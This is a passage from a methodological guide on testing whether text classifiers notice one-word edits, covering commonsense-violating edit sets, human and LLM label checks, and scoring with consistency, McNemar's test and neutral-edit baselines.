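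Human checks can have the same effect. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, had GPT-4o make 17 kinds of small change to existing test items, from spelling mistakes to negation. They discarded outputs that differed from the original by more characters than expected, and then had people check the rest in two stages:

1. Annotators saw the original and the edited text and judged whether GPT-4o had made the requested change. They also had to confirm that the result made sense and was fluent and grammatical.
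2. Annotators labelled the edited text without seeing the original label. They could answer "neutral" or "not sure", and the researchers dropped texts that received those answers.

Between 50% and 93% of the edits passed the first stage, depending on the kind of change. An annotator who followed the instructions would have rejected the gravel sentence, which is fluent and grammatical but doesn't make sense. A tester who borrows this procedure should therefore ask about grammar and believability separately during the validation described in the next section.

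The second stage is worth copying unchanged, since a tester can't assume that a language model's edit has produced the new label the prompt asked for. Negation is supposed to change the meaning, but it changed the label of only 53% of the film-review sentences, partly because the edits included weaker forms, such as "seldom", and double negatives.

Otmakhova and colleagues measured how often an edit changed a model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For negated film-review sentences, this happened 16–25% of the time across eight models. GPT-5's rate was 16.7% (confidence interval 10.5–25.4%, based on about 100 sentences), compared with an average of 3.6% over all 17 kinds of edit. These rates don't measure undersensitivity, because they count improvements as well as errors and because about half of the negated sentences kept their label. The evidence is also indirect because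 the researchers removed edits that didn't make sense.

Neither study found that a model has an advantage on tests it helped to write. GPT-4o's success at writing a kind of edit didn't predict how well it did when tested on that kind, and NLI models did no better on words suggested by a model of their own type. But these checks covered only believable text, so it still seems sensible to have one model write the edits and to test others.

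### Why repeated rewriting drifts

Some methods let a language model edit a text repeatedly until the classifier outputs the target label. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) present one such method, iFlip, in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*. An LLM rewrites the text, and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the label isn't the target, the LLM receives feedback and tries again, normally for up to five rounds.

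On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, rewrites by Llama 3.3 70B with written feedback changed the classifier's answer 90% of the time, compared with 42–64% for three earlier methods. But the rewrites were far from minimal, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.53, where identical texts score 1.

The bigger problem with using iFlip to test for undersensitivity is that it judges a rewrite by the classifier's prediction, not by the correct label. In one NLI example, the hypothesis says that a girl is outside, and the target label was "contradiction". The LLM's first rewrite of the premise put her "inside playing with a pink scooter", which made the target label correct. The classifier predicted "neutral", so iFlip treated the rewrite as a failure and tried again. By the fourth round, the premise had her riding the scooter indoors, and the classifier predicted "entailment".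 A tester would want to keep the first rewrite because it exposes the classifier's error, but iFlip discards it.

The text can drift far from the original. In another example, the premise describes a ballerina standing on the toes of one foot, and the hypothesis is that she hates this. The classifier predicted "contradiction", and the target was "neutral". Over five rounds, the LLM moved the ballerina to a packed theatre, a park at sunrise and a crowded beach, but the prediction never changed. A strict reader might say that no edit was needed, because the original premise doesn't indicate how she feels.

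Stopping at the first success keeps later rewrites from undoing it. When the researchers let a smaller LLM continue to the last round, its success rate on AG News fell from 78% to 51% with one type of feedback. In one case, a rewrite changed a man making designs in the dirt to a man cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, and the classifier gave the target answer, "contradiction". The next rewrite put the original man back into the sentence alongside the carpet cleaner, and the answer returned to "neutral".

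The researchers found that similarity dropped faster after the fourth round and suggest stopping after three or four. A one-word test needs stricter rules. The LLM can suggest several words at once, but it shouldn't receive feedback from the classifier, and a simple program should reject any output that changes more than the chosen word.

iFlip's user study also treated realism as a virtue. Its guidelines recommend a score of only 1 or 2 out of 6 for changing a story about Apple winning an innovation award into one about Apple winning the World Cup, because a company can't do that. For this test, that is close to what a commonsense-violating edit should look like, although it replaces more than one word.

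### Three complete sets

The sets below include the optional absurd neutral edit. The hypothesis in the NLI column is always "The dogs are running", and the claim in the fact-verification column is always "The bread is made from wheat."

| Version | Sentiment | NLI premise | Fact-verification evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The soup was full of flavour. | Two dogs are running through a field. | The bakery makes its bread only from wheat. |
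| Neutral edit | The broth was full of flavour. | Two dogs are running through a marsh. | The bakery bakes its bread only from wheat. |
| Absurd neutral edit | The brick was full of flavour. | Two dogs are running through a cloud. | The volcano makes its bread only from wheat. |
| Plausible control edit | The soup was full of bones. | Two dogs are walking through a field. | The bakery makes its bread only from barley. |
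| Commonsense-violating edit | The soup was full of nails. | Two dogs are driving through a field. | The bakery makes its bread only from gravel. |

The correct labels for the top three rows are positive, entailment and supported. For the bottom two rows they are negative, contradiction and refuted.

Some of these words replace earlier examples that weren't well matched. "Flamethrower" has twelve letters and "scowl" has five, so a classifier could treat them differently for reasons unrelated to absurdity. "Barley" replaces "rye" because it has as many letters as "gravel", while "rye" has half as many. "Driving" replaces "floating" because it is the same length as "walking" and a similarly ordinary verb.

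Sentiment is the hardest of the three tasks to write for because the absurd word has to make the sentence clearly negative, and many absurd sentences are puzzling rather than negative. "The soup was full of clocks" breaks commonsense, but readers might disagree about whether it is a complaint.

### Matching length, frequency and part of speech

Part of speech is the easiest property to match, and the replacement should also have the same grammatical form as the original word. "Bones" and "nails" are both plural nouns, and "walking" and "driving" are both "-ing" forms. An automatic tagger can check this, but it should tag the word in its sentence, because "nails" can also be a verb.

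A word's length matters both in letters and in the pieces a language model splits it into. Models split uncommon words, so "flamethrower" may reach the classifier as more pieces than "scowl". The tester should run both words through the classifier's own tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, and prefer pairs with the same number of pieces. Zgreabăn and colleagues avoided the problem by not replacing words that the models split.

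To compare the words' frequencies, a tester can look both up on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of how often a word occurs per billion words. A difference of 1 means one word is ten times as common as the other. A limit of 0.3, which lets one word be up to about twice as common as the other, seems reasonable, though no study appears to have established the best value.

A word's overall frequency is different from its probability in context. In MERGE, the replacements were at least as probable in their sentences as the original words, but the originals were about 0.5 higher on the Zipf scale, or roughly three times as common. The absurd word should be about as common overall as the plausible one but much less likely in the sentence. If the absurd words are rarer, a classifier might fail on those edits simply because its training data contained few examples of them.

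Testers can rarely match every pair perfectly, so they should also compare the averages over the whole set. If the absurd words are rarer or longer on average, it is better to replace the worst-matched pairs than to explain the difference afterwards.

Similarity of meaning can't be matched in the same way. "Gravel" is further from "wheat" in meaning than "barley" is, and that distance is part of what makes the gravel sentence absurd. A classifier that compares words by similarity may therefore reject "gravel" more easily than "barley", while what it has learned about bread biases it towards "supported". These effects can cancel out, so equal scores on the two kinds of edit don't prove that absurdity has no effect.

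## How to check the new label and the break with commonsense

The biggest threat to the test's validity is that readers may not agree on a label for an absurd sentence. Suppose a tester starts with "The waiter spilled soup on me, which was awful" and replaces "awful" with "delightful". The deciding word is now positive, so the tester records "positive" as the new correct label. Most readers, however, will hear sarcasm and call the sentence negative. A classifier that still answers "negative" matches those readers' label, but the test counts it as undersensitive.

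The sentence fails because it contains a second clue to the writer's attitude. Few people enjoy soup in their lap, so readers who reach "delightful" look for an interpretation that fits. It is better to drop the sentence than to tell annotators to take every word literally. They would probably then agree on "positive", but this would change the task, since a sentiment label is supposed to record the attitude that readers attribute to the writer.

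The gravel item doesn't have this problem because, in fact verification, the label describes a relation between two texts, and the tester can specify how to judge it. If the tester tells annotators to take the evidence as true, "only from gravel" refutes "The bread is made from wheat", however implausible the evidence is. Without that instruction, a careful annotator might suspect a misprint and answer "not enough information".

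Wrong labels do the most harm when they are more common among the absurd edits than the plausible ones. If 10% of the absurd edits and 2% of the plausible edits have the wrong label, a perfect classifier will seem eight percentage points less accurate on the absurd ones.

### Instructions, agreement and discards

Five people who didn't write the edits should label each text, without seeing the original text or the intended label. Nobody should label two versions from the same set, because the difference between them gives away the edit. For fact verification and NLI, the annotators need four rules:

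1. Treat the evidence or premise as true, even if it describes something impossible.
2. Use what you know about the meanings of words, but not about what usually happens. (Annotators need to know that gravel isn't wheat. They should ignore the fact that bakeries don't use it.)
3. Assume that both texts are about the same things, such as the same batch of bread.
4. Answer "cannot tell" if you would otherwise be guessing.

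SNLI's instructions allowed annotators to use world knowledge, so a tester who edits SNLI items has to state the second rule explicitly. For sentiment, annotators should judge the writer's attitude, including any sarcasm, and also have the "cannot tell" option.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) screened annotators with control questions, which were the 10% of items they had labelled themselves. Workers had to get at least 80% right on a ten-question quiz before starting, and every later page of ten questions contained another control. The controls for a word-change test should be undisputed items, or the quiz will select people who share the tester's opinion on the disputed ones.

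Requiring four of the five annotators to choose the intended label is a reasonable threshold. The table shows how often an item would pass under each of three rules if the annotators answered independently.

| Readers who would choose the intended label | Three of five | Four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 59% |

A simple majority lets through half of the items on which readers are evenly split, while unanimity discards many good ones.

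If either the absurd edit or its plausible control fails, the tester should discard both, because the comparison depends on matched pairs. The tester should not keep the waiter sentence with the label "negative", because it would then be a neutral edit and no longer fit its place in the set. The tester should also report how many edits of each kind failed. If annotators reject 30% of the absurd edits and 5% of the plausible ones, the remaining absurd edits are probably the easiest to label.

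### What people made of edited text

Human studies suggest that this check will remove many items. Most of these studies looked at adversarial attacks, which are programs that replace words until a classifier changes its answer. The replacements are supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, so the studies are only indirect evidence, but they show how often an edit fails to do what its maker intended.

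In the largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed 378 people film and business reviews, some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original texts but only 71.9% of the altered ones. For individual attacks, the figure ranged from 55.4%, close to guessing, to 87.5%. The number of changed words had no clear effect on whether people gave the expected label, so keeping an edit small doesn't guarantee a correct label.

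Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. On a clarity scale from 1 to 4, they rated the edited texts 2.60 and the originals 3.44. They suspected 86.8% of the edited texts they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found clearest. Unexpectedly, they were less suspicious of texts in which they noticed grammatical errors. Asking "is this natural?" therefore mixes several properties, which is another reason to ask about grammar and believability separately.

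Xu and colleagues found worse label problems in short Yelp reviews. They set three attacks to lower a classifier's accuracy to about 70%. Depending on the attack, annotators gave 33–69% of the edited reviews their original sentiment and 21–33% the opposite sentiment, and couldn't tell for the rest. Even for unedited reviews, only 86% of the annotators' answers matched the original label. The researchers concluded that the attacks "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, so the classifier's new answer is often right.

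The opposite failure, where an edit meant to change the label doesn't, is also common. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), five LLMs used two methods to rewrite texts to change their labels, and 90 people labelled samples of the results. The label had changed in only 42–73% of film reviews and 62–87% of news stories, depending on the model and method. For NLI, it had changed in 100% of cases for every model and method, which is suspiciously uniform.

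The wording of the question affects the answers too. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes whenever only a few words differ. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. Two well-known attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. By the same reasoning, a tester who wants to know the label should ask for it directly, because "wheat" and "gravel" make very similar sentences with different labels.

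### Rating how absurd the result is

A second group of people should judge whether the edited evidence breaks commonsense, without seeing the claim. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) provide a model for this in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 event descriptions, each with four endings. One group of 149 people sorted the events into categories, and another group of 50 rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100.

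| Category | Example | Answers that matched the researchers' category | Mean likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | chilling a drink using ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | chilling a drink using snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | chilling a drink using fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable ("nonsense" in the survey) | chilling a drink using yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. For example, people called 36% of the improbable events probable and 24% of the impossible ones nonsense.

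The slider separates events that happen from events that don't, but people rated impossible and nonsensical events equally unlikely, so a tester needs the category question to tell those two apart. The difference matters because a nonsensical edit is more likely to have no label. "The bakery makes its bread only from gravel" describes a ridiculous but definite situation that would make the claim false. It is hard to say what situation "only from yesterday" describes, and therefore what it refutes.

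Some events are unlikely even before the edit, so the tester should consider the difference in ratings within each pair as well as the absolute rating. One possible rule is to accept an absurd edit if its mean rating is below 10 and at least 40 points below that of its plausible control. These thresholds are only a starting point based on the averages above. The tester should also remove items that most people call nonsense.

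### Why sentence probability can't replace the ratings

Language models offer a cheaper measure. A model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the negative logarithm of that probability is called surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | preceding text)

A word's surprisal is higher when a model gives it a lower probability. Hu and colleagues found that average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings in all five neural models they tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. The differences remained when they controlled for how common the endings were.

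A tester has to classify individual sentences, and averages can hide many errors. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of sentences, one possible and one impossible, that differed in a single word. Each comparison used 154 English pairs with 35 models, or 57 Mandarin pairs with the models trained on Mandarin. A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

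They also varied how closely the word was related to the rest of the sentence. One set of sentences began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". "Doctor" is a typical ending, while "patient" and "guest" are unusual but possible. "Medication" and "stamp" are impossible, since neither can discover anything, but "medication" is related to cures and diseases. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B over all the English pairs, with the words from this example.

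| Possible word | Against a related impossible word ("medication") | Against an unrelated impossible word ("stamp") |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ("doctor") | 98.1% | 100% |
| Unusual, related ("patient") | 76.1% | 95.5% |
| Unusual, unrelated ("guest") | 31.0% | 79.4% |

In the hardest comparison, "guest" against "medication", every model scored at or below chance. Larger models did no better. In a separate experiment with the Pythia models, the smallest, with 14 million parameters, scored 29.7% on this comparison at the end of training, and one with 6.9 billion scored 28.4%.

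The study's impossible sentences all put a lifeless thing in a role that needs a living one, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. It is also indirect evidence about classifiers, because it compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences and did not test how they assign labels. But it is directly relevant to choosing replacement words. Bakers can make bread from acorns but not from ovens, yet a model could give "ovens" the higher probability after "The bakery makes its bread only from" because bakeries have ovens. A tester who relied on probability would then record the acorn sentence as the more absurd one.

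Later work suggests that the models contain better information than their probabilities show. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of sentences from different categories, such as baking a cake in an oven and in a freezer. They recorded each model's internal state at the final full stop of each sentence, then averaged the difference between the two states over many pairs. This average gave a direction from one category to the other in the model's internal space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

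In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat probability on every distinction tested. It also did better on deliberately difficult pairs, some of which came from the same collection as Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences. Results for smaller models were much less clear. The method requires access to the model's internals and a set of sentences that people have already sorted, so for most testers it is more work than asking people.

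### Language models as judges

LLMs can also replace annotators in the label check. In the more favourable of two comparisons, *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) tested two LLM judges against human labels on edited restaurant reviews. Crowd workers had rewritten the reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service, and five other workers had labelled every version. For 529 pairs of original and edited reviews, the judges decided whether the opinion of each aspect was the same in both.

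One judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the human majority on 92% of pairs. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other four 90–91% of the time, so this judge was about as reliable as one person. The other judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed on only 77–84% of pairs, mostly because it reported changes that the workers hadn't noticed.

Klein's full filter accepted an edit only if both judges found the intended change, no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. Of the edits it accepted, 94% were correct by the human labels, compared with 83% of all the pairs. However, it also rejected half of the correct edits. That is acceptable if edits are easy to produce, but the accepted ones may not be typical.

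Wang, Nguyen and colleagues report less encouraging results in *Truth or Twist?*, which compared 15 judge models with human participants. Even the best judges' estimates of the share of labels that had changed differed from people's by an average of 22.8 percentage points. The judges usually counted too many changes in film reviews and too few in NLI. BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the same datasets were generally the most accurate at the original tasks but were often among the worst judges. The judges that agreed most with people were LLMs that were unrelated to the one that wrote the edits and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. A classifier trained on a benchmark is also a poor choice of judge because it may share the shortcuts of the classifier under test.

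Both studies are indirect evidence, because their edits were meant to change labels but not to be absurd. Klein's filter would probably reject many edits that violate commonsense, since the Qwen judges in his tests rejected 28–56% of harmless synonym swaps, often because they rated the edited text as less fluent. The check can also be circular. If a judge's prior knowledge of the world leads it to label the gravel item "supported", the tester will discard the item as faulty, even though it might expose the same error in a classifier.

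For plausible controls, it seems reasonable to let a strong, independent LLM replace one or two of the five annotators. For absurd edits, people should decide until someone has compared LLM judges with people on such text.

### Belief bias and the human baseline

People also have priors. Psychologists call the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, rather than whether it follows, belief bias. *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (Ando, Morishita and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. If some animals are human beings and all animals are tomatoes, it follows that some humans are tomatoes. The correct NLI label is entailment, but someone who thinks about real humans and tomatoes may answer "contradiction". Someone could make the reverse mistake on the gravel item, because the claim that bread is made from wheat is easy to believe even though the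 evidence refutes it.

Experts can also mislabel such items, so a tester's own certainty is not enough to establish a label. In another of the paper's examples, the premises are that all canines are animals and that all animals are robots, and the conclusion is that no canine is a robot. The paper gives neutral as the correct label. But the premises imply that all canines are robots, and the dataset follows the traditional convention that the things named in an "all" sentence exist, so the label should be contradiction.

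Belief bias is also the reason to measure human accuracy on the same items. In an invented example, a classifier scores 95% on the plausible edits and 86% on the absurd ones, a gap of nine points. If people score 98% and 91%, their gap is seven points, so the classifier has only slightly more trouble with absurd text than they do. If people score 98% on both, they don't share the classifier's difficulty, and its whole gap needs another explanation. Do and Pavlick's participants did about equally well on general rules and exceptions, but their exceptions were all believable, so that result may not apply to absurd text such as gravel bread.

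The human baseline should not use the annotators who set the labels, since the discard rule has already selected items on which they agreed. New participants should get the same instructions as the classifier and choose from the same labels, without a "cannot tell" option. If the classifier is a prompted LLM, participants can read its prompt. A fine-tuned classifier has only training examples, so the fairest equivalent is probably to show participants some of those first. Participants will still score somewhat higher than they would on the full set of edits, because the discard rule removed the ambiguous items.

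## How to score a classifier on the edited texts

After the sets pass the label check, the tester runs the classifier on every text in them and computes four scores, which cover most of what the tester needs. In the formulas, f(x) is again the classifier's label for the original text x, O(x) is the correct label for x, and x′ is an edited text.

- accuracy on edited texts = (edited texts with f(x′) = O(x′)) / (all edited texts)
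- change rate = (edited texts with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / (all edited texts)
- consistency = (sets in which every text is right) / (all sets)
- commonsense gap = accuracy on plausible control edits − accuracy on commonsense-violating edits, counting only seeds with f(x) = O(x)

The tester should calculate accuracy and change rate separately for each kind of edit.

Accuracy can mislead when every edit changes the label in the same direction. Both label-changing edits in the bakery set turn "supported" into "refuted", so a program that prints "refuted" for every input scores 100% on them. Its change rate of 0% shows that its answer never changes. But change rate doesn't measure whether the predicted labels are correct, so a classifier that picks labels at random can have a fairly high change rate.

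*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed consistency as a score for contrast sets. One error fails the whole set, and the score doesn't show which text the classifier got wrong. Consistency also depends heavily on accuracy, as Johnson and Marasović (2023) point out in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* If a classifier gets k texts right in n pairs, the number of fully correct pairs must lie between k − n (or zero, if that is negative) and k/2.

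They therefore suggest also reporting relative consistency. This is the probability that the same number of right answers, scattered at random over the texts, would give no more fully correct pairs than the classifier achieved. In earlier results that they reanalysed, two models got 17.3% and 17.6% of pairs fully right, but their relative consistencies were about 0% and 97.8%. The first model had more right answers overall, but more of them were in pairs where it got the other text wrong. The calculation assumes that all texts are equally difficult, which is unlikely when half of them are absurd.

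The commonsense gap, like undersensitivity, counts only seeds that the classifier first got right. Two classifiers may therefore have gaps based on different seeds, so a fair comparison uses only the seeds that both got right. The tester should always report the two accuracies along with the gap, because a classifier can have a gap of zero either by getting every edit right or by ignoring the deciding word and failing equally on both kinds of edit.

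### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A fact-verification classifier chooses between "supported" and "refuted" and labels 184 of 200 seeds correctly. Its answers to the edits of those 184 seeds are as follows.

| | Absurd edit right | Absurd edit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible edit right | 110 | 46 | 156 |
| Plausible edit wrong | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 118 | 66 | 184 |

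Accuracy is 156/184 = 84.8% on the plausible edits and 118/184 = 64.1% on the absurd ones, so the commonsense gap is 20.7 points. The 110 seeds with both edits right and the 20 with both wrong add nothing to the gap. It equals (46 − 8)/184, where 46 is the number of seeds with only the plausible edit right and 8 is the number with only the absurd edit right.

To see how precise this is, write b for the 46 seeds where only the plausible edit is right, c for the 8 where only the absurd one is, and n for all 184:

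standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(54 − 7.85) / 184 = 3.7 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 13 to 28 points. Treating the plausible and absurd edits as unrelated groups would give a wider interval, about 12 to 29 points, because it ignores the pairing.

McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the imbalance between b and c. If absurdity made no difference, the 54 seeds with one right and one wrong answer should split about evenly, 27 to 27. The statistic is:

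(b − c)² / (b + c) = 38² / 54 = 26.7

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 26.7 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. If b + c is below about 25, the exact version of the test is safer. It works like counting heads in a series of coin tosses.

Readers can't check this from the two accuracies alone. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) gives the limits on how many items can be right both times when only the totals are known. Here, the number of seeds with both edits right could be anything from 90 to 118, and McNemar's statistic anything from about 15 to 38. All four counts fit in one line, so there is little reason to leave them out.

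Consistency over the original and the two label-changing edits is 110/200 = 55%, counting the 16 seeds that the classifier got wrong as failures. Relative consistency for the other 184 pairs of edits is about 99.9%, because the classifier got 110 pairs fully correct, and scattering its 274 right answers at random would give only about 102. This high score shows only that the errors tend to fall on the same seeds. The absurd edits cause most of the errors, which relative consistency doesn't measure.

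Detecting a smaller gap takes more seeds. If the two edits disagreed as often as they do here, the tester would need about 900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five points. These calculations also assume that the seeds are independent, which they aren't if all 200 use "gravel" as the absurd word. Those seeds would mostly test how the classifier handles "gravel" rather than how it handles absurdity in general.

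### When a changed answer is still wrong

If a classifier labels the original text correctly and changes its answer after a label-changing edit, its new answer must be correct when there are only two labels, but it may be wrong when there are three. In the dog example, changing "running" to "driving" makes "contradiction" the correct label, but the classifier may answer "neutral".

Suppose the invented example came from NLI instead, and in the 66 wrong answers to absurd edits the classifier kept "entailment" 40 times and chose "neutral" 26 times. Accuracy would still be 64.1%, but the change rate would be 78.3%. Only the 40 unchanged answers, 21.7% of the 184, are cases of undersensitivity. The tester should report the other 26 separately because they suggest a different problem. In those cases, the classifier seems to have responded to the new word without treating it as incompatible with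 the hypothesis.

Changes from one wrong label to another are common enough to matter. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports cases in which LLMs changed an incorrect NLI answer after the question was presented differently. The new label was also wrong in 15.1% of 823 such changes on MultiNLI and 9.2% of 578 on SNLI.

Two models can therefore change their answers equally often but lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models changed about 19.5% of their answers after the same kind of edit, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8. The paper attributes this difference to the first model switching more often between wrong labels. That model could also have corrected more of its mistakes, but only a full count of the changes would show this.

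### Why neutral edits are the baseline

A classifier may change its answer because the deciding word changed, or because it reacts to any edit. With two labels, a classifier that changes its answer after every edit gets all the label-changing edits right. Neutral edits show how much of a classifier's apparent sensitivity is a reaction to any edit.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how misleading results can be without this baseline. They took 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis and swapped the gender words. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When the researchers instead reworded one sentence, keeping the meaning and changing about as many tokens (the pieces a model splits text into), it changed 14.1%. The first figure alone would suggest gender bias, but a difference this small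 could easily be chance. For a 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

They also repeated part of a published study in which two Llama 3.1 models answered three questions about each of 100 patients. The edits swapped or removed gender words, or made the writing more uncertain or more colourful. Measuring change in five ways gave 120 comparisons against rewordings of matched size. Only five were significant, all for colourful language and the smaller model.

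The size of the baseline edit affects the comparison. As rewording grew from 5% to 60% of the tokens, the smaller Llama model's change rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. Several style edits seemed to have an effect when compared with adding a single irrelevant sentence, but not when compared with larger rewordings. A one-word neutral edit avoids most of this problem because it is about as large as the edits it is compared with.

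Running the unedited text again is a useful check on prompted LLMs, whose answers can vary from run to run, but not on fine-tuned classifiers, which normally give the same answer every time. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed closed models' answers about as often as asking the same question twice did. But repeated runs are not a sufficient baseline. Yang and colleagues found 14 combinations of edit, question and model in which the effect exceeded ordinary variation between runs, and 12 of those effects could not be distinguished from the effects of rewording. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the difference.

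This evidence is indirect, because most of the edits were meant to leave the correct answer unchanged and none was meant to be absurd. In one check that did use a label-changing edit, the researchers asked the Llama models "Is this patient male?" before and after swapping the gender words. The answers changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. These rates are 84 and 96 points higher than after rewording, so a strong effect is still visible after subtracting the baseline.

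For a word-change test with two labels, the simplest correction is a subtraction:

sensitivity above baseline = change rate on label-changing edits − change rate on neutral edits

A classifier that never changes its answer scores zero, as does one that always changes it. Suppose the invented fact-verification classifier also changed its answer on 12 of the 184 ordinary neutral edits (6.5%) and 30 of the absurd neutral edits (16.3%). Subtracting these baselines leaves 78.3 points for the plausible edits and 47.8 for the absurd ones. The gap grows from about 21 points to about 30 because some of the right answers on absurd edits probably came from a tendency to answer "refuted" to odd text. The subtraction is only a rough correction, since a classifier may respond to both the oddness and the deciding word in the same sentence.

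The bootstrap that Yang and colleagues describe works for this corrected gap, but McNemar's test does not. The tester draws 184 seeds at random with replacement, keeps all the versions of each seed together, and calculates the gap. After 1,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these gaps form a 95% interval.

If a neutral edit accidentally changes the meaning, the baseline is too high and real effects are harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore read a non-significant result as a sign that they couldn't distinguish the edit from rewording, not as proof that the edit had no effect.

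They also show that change rates miss shifts in confidence. In one experiment, making a biography female lowered the log-odds that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. Yet it raised the change rate by only 0.7 points more than rewording did. If a classifier provides probabilities, the tester can compare its whole output before the edit (P) and after it (Q) using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

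JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum over labels of P × log(P/M). With base-2 logarithms, the result runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no label in common. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, this measure detected moderate effects that the change rate nearly always missed. It doesn't show which way the probabilities moved, so the tester should also record whether the probability of the new correct label went up.

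### Changes that cancel out

Average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. Over all n seeds, including those that the classifier first got wrong:

change in accuracy = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / n

If 20 answers improve and 20 get worse, the result is zero. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in eight LLMs in July 2026. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks, using up to 500 questions from each. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it, and calculated Δᵢ, the change in accuracy on question i. From this they derived two scores:

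- instability = the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions
- worst-tail degradation = the average fall in accuracy on the 10% of questions that suffered most

The absolute value keeps gains and losses from cancelling. The table shows results for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
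|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average didn't change, but it lost nearly 20 points on its worst tenth of the questions. Across all four benchmarks, instability reached 13.6 points and worst-tail degradation reached 53.2 points.

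Random variation between samples can also produce positive scores, because absolute values never cancel. The researchers estimated this effect by comparing samples taken without the extra text with one another, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, it accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 points observed. Using the same noisy data to pick the worst questions and to measure them also exaggerates the fall. As a check, the researchers picked the questions using half of the samples and measured the fall with the other half. This gave slightly higher figures than those in the table.

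The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so a tester can't assume that seeds that are fragile for one classifier will be fragile for another. Letting GPT-4.1 reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, so the tester should also keep the reasoning setting fixed when comparing edits.

Gains and losses also largely cancel out in newer models. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), reversing the order of the answer options in 1,700 questions gave GPT-6.1 Sol a net gain of six correct answers, but 170 answers changed: 56 went from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right, and 52 from one wrong option to another. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making small edits, is closer to word-change testing. Replacing a word with one that people often confuse with it left accuracy nearly unchanged,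 but about fifty answers changed for each model.

This evidence is indirect, since none of these changes was meant to alter the correct answer. Still, a stable average on neutral edits doesn't prove that a classifier ignores the edits. A tester should report how many answers got better and how many got worse.

### Swapping the whole premise

Some classifiers hardly use the evidence at all, and for them a one-word edit is more delicate than necessary. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, introduced a cruder check, the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. For NLI, it works like this:

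1. Run the model on a premise and hypothesis, and keep the pair only if the answer is "entailment" or "contradiction".
2. Replace the premise with one from a random example in the same dataset. In the paper's illustration, "The dog barked" replaces a premise about men shuffling, while the hypothesis is still about the men.
3. Treat "neutral" as the new correct label, since two random sentences are rarely related.
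4. Record whether the answer changes, and average over five random premises per pair.

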